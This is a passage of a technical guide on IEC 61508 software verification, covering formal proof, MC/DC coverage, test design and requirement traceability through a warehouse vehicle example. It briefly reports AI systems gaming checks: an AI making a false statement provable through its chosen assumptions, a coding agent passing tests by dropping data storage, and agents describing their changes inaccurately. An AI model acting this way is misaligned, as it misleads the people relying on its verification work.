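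Part 3 classes the state machine as a semi-formal method and the pre- and postconditions as a formal one. The 61508 Association confirms that the 2010 edition still rates semi-formal methods HR at SIL 3 and formal methods HR at SIL 4. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020), a paper on proven software for safety controllers, states that formal methods are HR at SIL 3 as well, but the 1997 table rates them only R at that level.

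Annex A also lists formal verification among the techniques for module testing (Table A.5) and software verification (Table A.9). A lecture slide on the 1990s draft, *Safety Standards' Recomendations*, lists formal proof as highly recommended for SIL 4 modules, but a team should take the recommendation levels from its own copy of the standard.

According to *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020), major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods compulsory at SIL 4. Britain's Ministry of Defence required them for safety-critical software in a 1997 standard, first drafted in 1989, but a later issue recommended civil standards, including IEC 61508.

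### What the main formal techniques establish

A model checker tests a property in every state that a model can reach. *Formal*, a small checking tool, illustrates this with the puzzle of measuring four litres using a three-litre and a five-litre jug. It visits 16 states and confirms that neither jug ever holds more than its capacity. When a property fails, the tool returns a shortest sequence of steps leading to the failure.

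For the vehicle, the team can reduce the inputs to near or far, slow or fast, fault or no fault, and reset or no reset. With three states, that makes 48 cases. Suppose a designer forgets the reset button in the last row of the state table. A model checker testing the property "after a fault, the vehicle drives only once someone has pressed reset" would report a sequence in which a fault appears, the fault clears, and the vehicle drives. If a model checker shows that a design cannot deadlock, the 61508 Association accepts this as evidence of the highest rigour. However, the result applies only to the model, and the code may still behave differently.

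Deductive proof can deal with the code itself. As *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017) explains, a tool first generates proof obligations, which are statements whose truth implies that the program meets its specification. A person or an automated prover then proves each one. Take this code for the vehicle:

```
if fault:                s′ = Fault stop
else if s = Fault stop:  s′ = Person stop if reset, otherwise Fault stop
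else if d ≤ 2000 and (v > 300 or s ≠ Driving):
                         s′ = Person stop
else:                    s′ = Driving
```

Under postcondition 3, a stopped vehicle must not drive off while a person is within 2 m. Only the last line sets the state to Driving, and the program reaches it only if the condition on the third branch is false. When d ≤ 2000 and s ≠ Driving, that condition is true, so the program cannot reach the last line and the postcondition holds. The argument covers all 240 million combinations of inputs and states without testing any of them. If the programmer had typed d < 2000, the proof would fail for a person at exactly 2,000 mm.

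Abstract interpretation calculates with ranges instead of individual values. Suppose a later version of the program computes the stopping distance from the speed, using v². With v between 0 and 2,000, v² can reach 4,000,000, but a 16-bit variable holds at most 65,535. A small controller would keep only the remainder after division by 65,536, which is 2,304, and calculate a stopping distance of 0.6 m at full speed instead of 1.93 m. An analyser given the range of v reports the possible overflow without running the program.

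IEC defines abstract interpretation as sound, meaning that the analysis never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. Guaranteeing this leads to false alarms. If the program subtracts one distance from another only after checking that the first is larger, an analyser that tracks each variable separately may still warn of a negative result. The technique suits general properties, such as freedom from overflow. It will not show whether the vehicle stops for people unless someone expresses that requirement as a property to check.

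### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from definitions and assumptions. The vehicle's specification uses the distance from the sensor to the person. If the forks stick out half a metre in front of the sensor, the program can satisfy every postcondition and the forks can still hit the person.

The assumptions can also be impossible to satisfy. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI that had to formalise the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. The AI declared x to be a whole number, and since no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false conclusion became provable. Similarly, if a typing error turned the vehicle's precondition into 10000 ≤ d ≤ 0, no reading could satisfy it, so a prover would accept every postcondition, even for a program that never brakes. A team can guard against this by finding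 one normal input that meets the precondition.

Even when the specification and the proof about the source code are correct, the compiler may translate that code wrongly. One solution is to use a compiler such as CompCert, whose developers proved that it translates C faithfully. Another is to prove properties of the compiled program directly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports such a proof for a complete Linux program on ordinary PC processors. Proofs about the program still don't cover hardware problems, such as a worn brake or a modified processor. *The Use of Formal Methods* gives the example of someone altering the processor's microcode, the built-in instructions that carry out each machine operation.

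### Industrial use and the objection from cost

The best-known results come from small, critical programs. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. Ladkin notes that teams writing in SPARK, the restricted form of Ada, can rule out whole classes of run-time errors.

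Railway engineers use the B method, in which they refine a mathematical specification step by step into a program and prove each step. They have used it for the automatic pilots of metro trains. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* describes a smaller controller that is not limited to railways. Proof replaces unit and integration testing of its software, leaving only validation tests. The software is simple enough for the tools to find most of the proofs automatically, so engineers can develop it without being experts in formal methods.

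Despite such successes, most companies don't use formal methods. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020), which looks back on 25 years of the B method, notes that industry sees formal methods as difficult and costly. *A Survey of Static Formal Methods for Building Dependable Industrial Automation Systems* (2021) places most of the work on formal methods in factory and process automation at technology readiness levels 3 to 5 out of 9, roughly from proof of concept to trials in a realistic setting.

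CompCert gives an idea of the effort formal proof takes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that its development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines for the Rocq proof assistant. Specialists who can do this work are rare, and a warehouse vehicle manufacturer could reasonably have preferred to spend the money on testing.

The usual argument for formal verification is that finding mistakes early saves money later. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025), a case study of safety controllers by CERN and the German research centre GSI, makes this argument and suggests that organisations without their own experts hire a verification team. The argument is plausible because many defects arise before coding, but it depends on being able to find and pay the experts.

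### Proofs written by AI

AI has reduced the work needed to write proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs with huge numbers of generated inputs, and the formal-methods company Theorem worked on the proofs with Anthropic, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

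OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the team automatically converted existing tests into formal specifications, and how Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could make the program fail. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. At CompCert's rate, the full 180 million lines would have taken nearly 13,000 person-years. AI-written proofs may well be wordier than human ones, but even after a large correction for this, the work would be more than any company could have paid experts to do.

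Most of these proofs show that a program handles memory correctly, which could also be true of a stop function that never brakes. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published specification, which is closer to what a safety function needs. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a similar result for lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a file always restores the original. Lorica contrasts this with a database that still passed its tests after a coding agent made it six times faster by no longer storing the data.

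In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a specialist at the formal-methods firm Galois found that the AI agent Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to manage the project. People now have more work checking the specification than writing proofs. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that produced formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. The proof language Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original. In another benchmark, AI-written models of real systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

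The proof checker deserves some scrutiny too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug in Lean's logic and advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code.

The vehicle team can write and review the precondition and the five postconditions, which fit on half a page, and have an AI write the proof for a checker to verify. The team should also test the specification by submitting two deliberately bad programs, one that never brakes and one that never drives. If the checker accepts a proof for either, the specification is too weak.

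### IEC TS 61508-3-2 and the third edition

In August 2024, IEC published IEC TS 61508-3-2, a technical specification on using "mathematical and logical techniques", its term for formal methods. The introduction says that software developed with the methods recommended in Annexes A to C of Part 3 can still fail at run time, but that developers can now exclude many types of run-time failure.

The document is organised around assurance points. An assurance point consists of two items, such as a design and a program, and a property relating them that someone could prove mathematically. For the vehicle, the items could be the state machine and the C code, and the property could be that both make the same transitions. IEC notes that a full proof may be too long for an assessor to check reliably, which is a good reason to use an automated checker.

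The technical clauses follow the order of five proposals that Ladkin made in 2010:

| Clause | What Ladkin proposed that developers show | Question for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 5, requirements | The specification is rigorous, consistent and relatively complete | Do any of the postconditions conflict? |
| 6, architecture and design | The design fulfils the specification | Does the state machine satisfy all five postconditions? |
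| 7, source code | The code fulfils the design | Does the C code make the same transitions? |
| 8, compilation | The compiled program fulfils the source code | Did the compiler preserve every comparison? |
| 9, run-time errors | Run-time errors do not contribute to dangerous failures | Can v² overflow? |

Clause 7 needs explaining because a project may have more than one kind of source code. If the team generates C automatically from a state machine, either could count as the source. The specification uses the term "executable source code level" for source code that completely describes the program's exact behaviour. The team has to choose and name this level so that an assessor knows which translations need evidence.

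A team does not have to cover every assurance point. According to IEC, success at some or all of them increases confidence that the software meets the requirements of its SIL, and so raises the software's systematic capability. A small team could start with clauses 5 and 9, since the vehicle's specification is short and analysers for run-time errors need little manual work.

According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* (2026), the third edition of Part 3 clarifies the requirements on formal methods in every phase of the software lifecycle and refers to the technical specification. The technical specification still refers to the 2010 edition, as does its German version, which DIN (2026) lists with a date of February 2026. A team working to the 2010 edition can therefore use the specification as it stands, but a team moving to the third edition should check whether the clause numbers still match.

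## Measuring test coverage of program code

Unlike a proof, which covers every input, a test covers only the input the tester chose. A team that relies on testing therefore needs to know how much of the program its tests have exercised. Structural coverage measures this as the share of the program's parts that run at least once during testing. As Qt Group's *Code Coverage for Safety-Critical Programs* explains, a tool inserts instructions into the code before compilation to record which parts run.

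### The four measures in Table B.2

Table B.2 in Part 3's Annex B lists four kinds of structural coverage, each with a target of 100%. Parasoft's *Guide to Achieving Functional Safety in Industrial Automation* reproduces the table from the 2010 edition. A condition is a single true-or-false test, such as "near". A decision is the whole expression that determines which branch the program takes.

| Row | Measure | What the tests must do | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
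|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7a | Entry points | Call every function | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| 7b | Statements | Execute every statement | R | HR | HR | HR |
| 7c | Branches | Take every decision both ways | R | R | HR | HR |
| 7d | Conditions (MC/DC) | Show that each condition can change its decision's outcome on its own | R | R | R | HR |

The rows share the number 7, so they are alternatives under the standard's numbering convention. Read literally, this would let a SIL 3 team choose entry-point coverage alone, since that row is also HR. The 61508 Association rules this out by making the requirements cumulative, so assessors look for full entry-point coverage at every SIL, statement coverage from SIL 2, branch coverage from SIL 3 and MC/DC at SIL 4. The team usually needs to measure only the strictest kind that applies because, as *Efficient Test Data Generation for MC/DC with OCL and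 Search* (2024) notes, full MC/DC includes full statement and branch coverage.

NASA requires full MC/DC for its own safety-critical code and lists IEC 61508-3 as requiring it at SIL 1 to 3. Parasoft's table and the Association's checklist agree with each other but conflict with NASA's listing.

### Testing the stop decision

In C, the vehicle's stop rule might look like this:

```
if ((near && moving) || fault)
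    brake();
```

Three letters can describe each test by giving the values of "near", "moving" and "fault" in that order. TTF, for example, means that a person is near, the vehicle is moving and the sensor reports no fault.

| Test | Required result | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|
| TTF | Stop | Runs the brake command, which completes statement coverage |
| FTF | No stop | Takes the decision the other way, which completes branch coverage |
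| TFF | No stop | Differs from TTF only in "moving" |
| TFT | Stop | Differs from TFF only in "fault", which completes MC/DC |

MC/DC requires a pair of tests for each condition. *Annotating Control-Flow Graphs for Formalized Test Coverage Criteria* (2024) formally defines this pair as two tests that differ only in that condition and produce different outcomes. The pair is TTF and FTF for "near", TTF and TFF for "moving", and TFF and TFT for "fault". One test can belong to several pairs, so these three conditions need only four tests.

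According to Qt Group, MC/DC generally requires N + 1 tests for N conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ᴺ. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) describes a way to find sets this small automatically for decisions in which each condition appears only once.

### Two coding mistakes

Suppose a programmer thinks the vehicle should ignore readings from a faulty sensor and writes "near AND moving AND NOT fault". This program passes the tests TTF and FTF, so the team can report 100% branch coverage with no failed tests. To reach full MC/DC, the team also has to show that "fault" can change the outcome. In this program, "fault" can change the outcome only when "near" and "moving" are both true, so every MC/DC set must include TTT. The test fails because the vehicle is required to stop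 in that case, but the program lets it drive on.

Another programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes "near AND (moving OR fault)". The plain-sentence version of the requirement allowed this misreading. The table compares both programs with the requirement on all eight inputs, with wrong results in bold.

| Test | Required result | near AND moving AND NOT fault | near AND (moving OR fault) |
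|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| FTF | No stop | No stop | No stop |
| TFF | No stop | No stop | No stop |
| TFT | Stop | **No stop** | Stop |
| TTT | Stop | **No stop** | Stop |
| FTT | Stop | **No stop** | **No stop** |
| FFT | Stop | **No stop** | **No stop** |
| FFF | No stop | No stop | No stop |

The program with misplaced brackets passes TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT, and these four tests also give it full MC/DC. The team would have met the coverage target for SIL 4 with a vehicle that may keep driving when its sensor breaks. Using FFT instead of FTF would also have given 100% coverage, but it would have exposed the mistake. A tester who is only trying to raise coverage has no reason to choose FFT over FTF.

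A tester working from the requirement does have a reason to test a fault with nobody near, which is FFT or FTT. The rewritten sentence requires the vehicle to brake whenever the sensor reports a fault, "whether or not it detects a person", and this is the obvious test for the last clause.

Tests should therefore come from the requirements, and the team should use coverage to find out what those tests missed. Aviation works this way. *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013) explains that the aircraft software standard DO-178C requires tests for every requirement but doesn't specify how many each one needs. Developers add tests until they reach the code coverage the standard requires for the software's criticality. When a branch remains uncovered, they have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

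*Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) applies the MC/DC rules to the requirements themselves and adds tests at boundary values. This would expose the reversed fault condition, because any MC/DC set for the stop rule contains a test with a fault. It could still miss the misplaced brackets, since TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT are also a valid set for the correct rule. With only three inputs, the vehicle's team should run all eight combinations. MC/DC is more useful for longer decisions, where running every combination would take too many tests.

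Coverage also cannot reveal missing code. If the programmer forgets the specified check for a sensor that keeps repeating its last reading, there is no statement, branch or condition for the tool to report as uncovered. The tests can reach 100% on all four measures, and a vehicle whose sensor is stuck at 5 m will still drive into a person. To find the omission by testing, the team has to feed the program the same reading for a second and check that the vehicle brakes.

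### When the tests cannot reach 100%

The 61508 Association expects the team to record an appropriate and justifiable reason for any missing coverage. Defensive code is the most common candidate for a justified gap, and IEC acknowledges in Part 7 that taking both sides of every branch may be impractical for some of it.

The vehicle's program, for example, has three states, but a careful programmer adds a branch that brakes if the state variable ever holds a fourth value. Only corrupted memory could cause this, so no normal test drive will reach the branch. A unit test can reach it by writing the invalid value into the variable before calling the function. The test-tool company LDRA suggests collecting most of the coverage from tests of the whole system and using unit tests for code that normal operation cannot reach.

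Even a unit test cannot execute some code. For example, after a fatal error, the program might apply the brake and loop until someone switches off the power. If the coding standard requires a return statement after the loop, that statement will never run. A usable justification for not covering it would be: "Line 212 follows a loop that ends only at power-off. The coding standard requires the return statement. A reviewer confirmed that no safety action depends on it."

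A condition that no test can cover may indicate a mistake. Suppose a programmer writes "speed > 300 AND speed > 0", meaning to guard against negative readings. To show that the second condition matters, a test would need a speed above 300 but not above 0, which is impossible. The second condition is redundant, and the programmer should delete it instead of justifying the gap in coverage. If the vehicle needs a guard against negative readings, it belongs somewhere else.

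The result also depends on how the tool counts coverage. C stops evaluating a decision as soon as its outcome is certain, so in test FTF the program never evaluates "moving". MathWorks' *Types of Model Coverage* warns that this short-circuit evaluation can make 100% MC/DC unattainable for parts of a model. According to Razorcat's *TESSY coverage measurements* (2024), functions without decisions had no MC/DC result in earlier versions of the tool, but since version 3.2 they score 100% as soon as a test enters them. A project's average could rise after such an update without any new tests, so the report should identify the tool, its version and its settings.

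Line coverage is even less stable, and Table B.2 does not include it. In Qt Group's example, reformatting one line of a small program raised its line coverage from 80% to almost 82% with the same test.

Even a reliable coverage percentage counts every untested statement equally. If the vehicle's tests cover 98% of the statements, the other 2% could include the code that displays a message on the maintenance screen or the code that brakes after a sensor fault. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) mentions a Google project, Productive Coverage, that tries to treat some gaps as more important than others. For a safety function, somebody should read the list of uncovered lines, however short it is.

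### Choosing the test values

The coverage measures do not specify which distances or speeds to test. The comparison "d ≤ 2000" is true at 1,000 mm and false at 5,000 mm, so tests at those two distances cover it fully. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed "d < 2000" by mistake. A proof would catch this mistake, but the only test that would expose it is one at exactly 2,000 mm.

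Boundary value analysis provides that test. Table B.2 rates it R at SIL 1 and HR at SIL 2 and above. For the vehicle, the tester would try distances of 1,999, 2,000 and 2,001 mm and speeds of 300 and 301 mm/s. IEC advises paying special attention to zero because it is a common source of errors. A distance of 0 mm could mean that a person is touching the sensor, or that the sensor has lost power and is returning nothing.

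The boundaries lie between equivalence classes, which are ranges of input that the program should treat the same way. IEC 61508 requires at least one test from each class. The vehicle has three classes of distance (up to 2,000 mm, up to 10,000 mm, and readings beyond the permitted range), three of speed (up to 300 mm/s, up to 2,000 mm/s, and higher), and two for the fault signal. Three tests could cover every class, while testing every combination would take 18.

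IEC 61508 allows testers to derive the classes from either the specification or the structure of the code. Classes derived from the code miss any case the programmer missed. If the programmer forgot about readings beyond 10,000 mm, for example, no class will cover them. Table B.2 rates the technique R up to SIL 3 and HR at SIL 4. Table B.3, which covers tests that ignore the program's internal structure, rates it HR from SIL 2.

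Error guessing relies on the tester's experience and is recommended (R) at every SIL. IEC's examples include pressing buttons too fast or two at once. On the vehicle, a tester might hold down the reset button while unplugging the sensor.

#### Error seeding

Error seeding checks the tests themselves. Someone deliberately puts known mistakes into the program, and the team counts how many the tests find. IEC gives a formula for estimating how many real errors remain:

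seeded errors found / all seeded errors = real errors found / all real errors

Suppose the team seeds 20 errors in the program, and its tests find 16 of them along with 12 real errors. The tests found 80% of the seeded errors, so they probably found about 80% of the real ones too. That would mean the program had about 15 real errors, and about three remain.

The estimate depends on the seeded mistakes resembling real ones in type and position, as IEC cautions. For example, if a tool seeds mistakes into the correct stop rule by swapping an AND for an OR, an OR for an AND, or by dropping or negating a condition, the four MC/DC tests find all of them, and the formula gives an estimate of zero remaining errors. Yet the same tests miss the misplaced brackets, a kind of mistake the tool never seeded. Table B.2 rates error seeding no higher than R at any SIL.

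Mutation testing automatically generates many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, compared mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source programs totalling 321,000 lines. Tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, regardless of their coverage. This supports using mutants in place of real faults, as many studies of coverage do.

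### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

The best-known study is Inozemtseva and Holmes's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They built 31,000 test suites for five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines, by randomly selecting tests that the developers had written. They made a thousand suites of each size for each program, then measured the coverage of every suite and the share of mutants it detected.

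When suite size was ignored, coverage correlated strongly with effectiveness, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 would mean that the suite with higher coverage always detected more mutants. But larger suites both cover more code and detect more mutants, and the correlations were lower among suites with the same number of tests. They fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero for the program Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI.

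The kind of coverage made little difference either. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but is a poor target. They also concluded that aviation's MC/DC requirement may raise costs without necessarily improving quality.

That conclusion goes further than their data support for safety-critical software. Every test suite in the study was a selection from a developers' complete suite, and the complete suites covered between 27% and 91% of statements, so none could have reached the 100% that Table B.2 requires. Some of the earlier studies that Inozemtseva and Holmes reviewed found that coverage began to matter only at very high levels. The strictest measure in their own study, which requires every combination of conditions, also differs from MC/DC. The results are good evidence against treating 80% coverage as proof of good testing, but they provide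 little evidence about the effect of covering the last few per cent.

Other studies have found a stronger relationship. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) measured how well coverage predicts the quality of a project's own test suite across many open-source projects, which is closer to a developer's situation than comparing thousands of random selections. Statement coverage was the best predictor of how many mutants the tests detected, ahead of branch and path coverage. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* summarises a study by Kochhar and colleagues, which used real bugs from two large systems and found a moderate correlation with coverage in one and a strong one in the other.

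These findings support measuring coverage but give little support to the order of the rows in Table B.2. The argument for stricter measures at higher SILs rests mainly on examples such as the reversed fault condition, a mistake that MC/DC always catches but branch coverage can miss. None of these studies tested whether such mistakes are common enough in real safety software to justify the extra tests.

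What a test checks matters as much as what code it runs. For example, a test can execute the brake command but check only that the program did not crash. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports that Zhang and Mesbah found a strong correlation in Java programs between the effectiveness of tests and their number of assertions, the statements that compare actual results with expected ones. An assessor who sees 100% coverage should still read the assertions in a few of the tests.

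#### Tests written by AI

Expected results are a particular problem when an AI model writes the tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Each model received either the corrected code or the buggy code. They then counted how many bugs the tests detected. A test detected a bug if it passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

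When the models worked from corrected code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across models. Among tests from a single model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. Coverage could therefore help a team choose between models, but it was a poor guide for comparing test suites from the same model.

When the models worked from buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to detecting the bugs, regardless of how the researchers grouped the results. The models often wrote tests that treated the bug as intended behaviour. In one case, a method should have found two pieces of text equal but returned "false" because they had different data types, and the model wrote a test that required "false".

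The same could happen with the vehicle. A model given only the code "near AND (moving OR fault)" may well write test FFT with "no stop" as the expected result. The test would pass and coverage would rise, but if someone later corrected the code, the test would fail. The models in this study date from 2025 and newer ones may find more bugs, but no model can reliably infer from the code alone what the vehicle was supposed to do. The team should give the model the requirement and have someone check the expected results against it before running the tests.

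## Tracing requirements to code and tests, and back

Coverage measures do not detect a missing safety check that nobody programmed, or a function that nobody asked for if some test runs it. To find both problems, a team keeps links between its requirements and the design, code and tests that follow from them.

Forward traceability links each requirement to the later design, code and tests that meet it. On the vehicle, it would reveal the forgotten check for a sensor that keeps repeating its last reading. Backward traceability links each piece of design, code or test to a requirement that justifies it. A piece without that justification makes the program more complex and may serve no real requirement.

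### Where the second edition asks for links

The University of Edinburgh lecture *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024) reproduces IEC's list of the points where traceability is valuable, with nine for forward traceability and seven for backward.

| Item | Forward link from | Backward link to |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | – | Perceived safety needs |
| Software safety requirements | System safety requirements | – |
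| Architecture | Software safety requirements | Software safety requirements |
| Detailed design | Software safety requirements | Architecture |
| Code | – | Detailed design |
| Module and software integration tests | Software design | – |
| Hardware/software integration tests | Design requirements for that integration | – |
| Validation plan | Software safety requirements | Software safety requirements |
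| Modification plan | Software safety requirements | Software safety requirements |
| Verification plan | Software design | Software design |
| Plan for functional safety assessment | Clause 8 of Part 3 | – |

In this list, code has only a backward link and module tests have only a forward link. If a programmer skips part of the design, the team finds out when the test for that part cannot run. In practice, a single table can record both directions, so there is little reason to record only the listed links.

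According to Perforce's *What Is IEC 61508?*, forward traceability is recommended (R) at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommended (HR) at SIL 3 and 4. Backward traceability is also HR at SIL 3, and teams should check their own copy of the standard for the other levels. A SIL 2 team should still maintain links, because at every SIL the 61508 Association expects each software requirement to link to a system requirement and reviewers to confirm that each phase covers all the safety requirements of the previous one. This is hard to demonstrate without some kind of trace table.

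### A trace table for the vehicle

In this table, SYS marks a system requirement, SR a software requirement and T a test.

| System requirement | Software requirement | Design | Function | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS-1: stop for people | SR-1: leave Driving if a person is within 2 m and speed exceeds 0.3 m/s | State machine | next_state() | T-1 |
| SYS-1 | SR-2: stay stopped while a person is within 2 m | State machine | next_state() | T-2 |
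| SYS-2: stop if a sensor fails | SR-3: brake on a fault signal, with or without a person | State machine | next_state() | T-3 |
| SYS-2 | SR-4: treat identical distance readings for 1 second while moving as a fault | Sensor monitor | check_stuck() | **none** |
| SYS-2 | SR-5: treat a speed reading above 2 m/s as a fault | Sensor monitor | check_speed() | T-5 |
| SYS-3: restart by hand after a fault | SR-6: leave Fault stop only on reset | State machine | next_state() | T-6 |
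| **none** | **none** | **none** | auto_reset() | T-7 |

SR-4 has no test. The programmer wrote check_stuck(), so the requirement looks finished in the code, but nobody has shown that the vehicle brakes when the sensor sticks. A coverage report might also show this gap, unless another test happens to repeat a distance for a second without checking the result. If the programmer had forgotten the function too, SR-4's row would have two gaps, but the coverage report would show neither because there would be no code to cover.

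The function auto_reset() has a test but no requirement. Suppose a programmer added it during commissioning to clear faults after 60 seconds, to avoid walking across the warehouse to press the button. T-7 tests the function and passes, so it counts towards coverage. T-6 also passes, because it checks for only ten seconds that the vehicle stays in Fault stop. But the function violates SR-6, and a vehicle with a loose sensor cable could drive off by itself a minute after stopping.

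The team has to start from the code to find auto_reset(), because a table built from the list of requirements would have no row for it. A script can report every function in the compiled program that is missing from the table, and every requirement with an empty cell.

The script cannot judge whether a link is correct. Someone could link auto_reset() to SR-6 to clear the last warning, because both concern resets. Only a person who reads the two together will notice that they contradict each other. The team should delete the function. If the site needs automatic resets, someone has to propose a new requirement and analyse its hazards.

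### What the assessor checks

The Association's assessors check that every software requirement has a unique identifier. The team should also never reuse an identifier. If it deletes SR-2 and renumbers the rest, "SR-5" in an old test report will refer to a different requirement from "SR-5" in the current specification.

Once the team has approved a version of the specification as a baseline, any new or modified requirement must link to a change request. An assessor can compare two versions, notice that a distance has changed from 2 m to 1.8 m, and ask for the request that explains why. If there isn't one, somebody may have reduced the distance just to make the vehicle brake less often.

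For each requirement in the sample, the assessor can follow the links through design and code to a test result. Integration and validation test records must identify the software revision tested. If T-1 passed on version 1.3 and the vehicles run version 1.5, the trace leads to a test result for software that differs from what the vehicles run.

An assessor who samples requirements tests only the forward links, from requirements to code and tests. The assessor could also sample functions and ask what justifies each one, but a small sample would probably miss a single unjustified function. A better check is for the team to run its script on the whole program while the assessor watches.

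At SIL 3 the Association also looks for a complete set of traceable verification and validation measures to match the requirements.

### How traces go wrong

Projects seldom plan their traceability links, according to Rempel's *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (2016). Teams often add them as an afterthought and make mistakes that go undetected. Rempel cites an analysis of documents that medical device makers submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration, which publishes guidance on traceability. All the makers tried to follow the guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies, including missing links, redundant links and links at the wrong level of detail.

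Links added after the code is written tend to be based on matching names. Someone filling in the vehicle's table the week before an assessment may never have seen the design discussions, and will link a requirement that mentions "reset" to a function with "reset" in its name. Adding the links while writing the code takes a few seconds per function, and the programmer still knows why the function exists.

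A link can also be correct but too coarse to be useful. If the team links all six software requirements to the file stop.c and to "Test report 3", every cell is full, but readers can't see that SR-4 has no test. The links need to be detailed enough to answer the questions people will have, which for the vehicle means linking to individual functions and tests.

Other links become stale. If a programmer moves the stuck-sensor check into next_state() and leaves check_stuck() empty, SR-4 still links to the empty function. The script does not report this because both functions are already in the table. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* that teams often postpone or omit updating links when code changes. They add that AI coding agents typically produce code without explicit links, and that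 the agents' descriptions of their changes are not always accurate.

Rempel built a prototype that can recheck a project's links whenever someone changes the software or its documents. *ReqToCode* (2026) proposes embedding the links in the code. In the vehicle's code, a programmer could write "SR-4" in a marker above the function, and the build could fail if the specification contained no such requirement. The marker would move with the function, but it would stay in place even if someone changed what the function does.

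### Working a change through

Part 4 of the standard defines impact analysis as determining how a change to a function or component will affect others, in the same system or elsewhere. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, say that IEC 61508 gives no guidance on how to do this. Developers and assessors are free to agree on a method, but companies new to the field are "totally in the dark". Inadequate analyses have delayed products by months or years, and some products never received approval.

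Their own procedure starts by following the trace links to the affected code, tests, manuals and earlier hazard analyses. The team then assesses the risks of making the change and of doing nothing before deciding which tests and reviews to carry out.

Suppose the warehouse wants to raise the vehicle's top speed from 2 to 2.5 m/s. The stopping distance rises to 2.83 m, so the team proposes increasing the 2 m limit to 3 m. The change request must state the reason, the scope and the hazards the change may affect. An authorized person approves the change after the impact analysis.

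The links from SYS-1 lead to SR-1, SR-2, next_state(), T-1 and T-2, but not to SR-4 or SR-5, which belong to SYS-2. A search for "2 m/s" finds SR-5 but not SR-4, which mentions neither a speed nor a distance limit. The vehicle will now travel 2.5 m instead of 2 m in the second it takes to recognise a stuck sensor. Including braking, the total rises from 3.93 m to 5.33 m. To keep it at 3.93 m, the check would have to react after 0.44 seconds, which would probably cause more false alarms.

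If the team had recorded the top speed as an assumption with its own identifier and linked it to every requirement that depends on it, they would have found SR-4 by following the links.

| Item | Effect of the change | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| SYS-1, SR-1, SR-2 | The limit becomes 3 m | Rewrites and reviews them |
| SR-4 | One second may be too long | Chooses a new time and writes the missing test |
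| SR-5 | The limit becomes 2.5 m/s | Rewrites and reviews it |
| next_state(), check_stuck(), check_speed() | Constants change | Repeats the code review, module tests and coverage measurement |
| T-1, T-2 | The boundary moves from 2,000 to 3,000 mm | Changes the test values and expected results |
| T-3, T-5, T-6 | None | Runs them again unchanged |
| Hazard analysis, operator's manual | The vehicle is faster and stops further from people | Updates both |

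Re-verification means checking the changed modules, and any others they affect, against the revised requirements. Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests to see whether the change has broken anything that used to work. The Association's checks for modifications include both, and revalidation of the complete system.

T-5 shows why the unchanged tests matter. The program uses 2000 both as the distance limit in millimetres and as the top speed in millimetres per second. If a programmer replaces every 2000 with 3000, the program will pass all the revised distance tests. But T-5 inputs a speed of 2,800 mm/s, which should count as a fault under both the old limit and the new one. The changed program accepts that speed, so the test fails.

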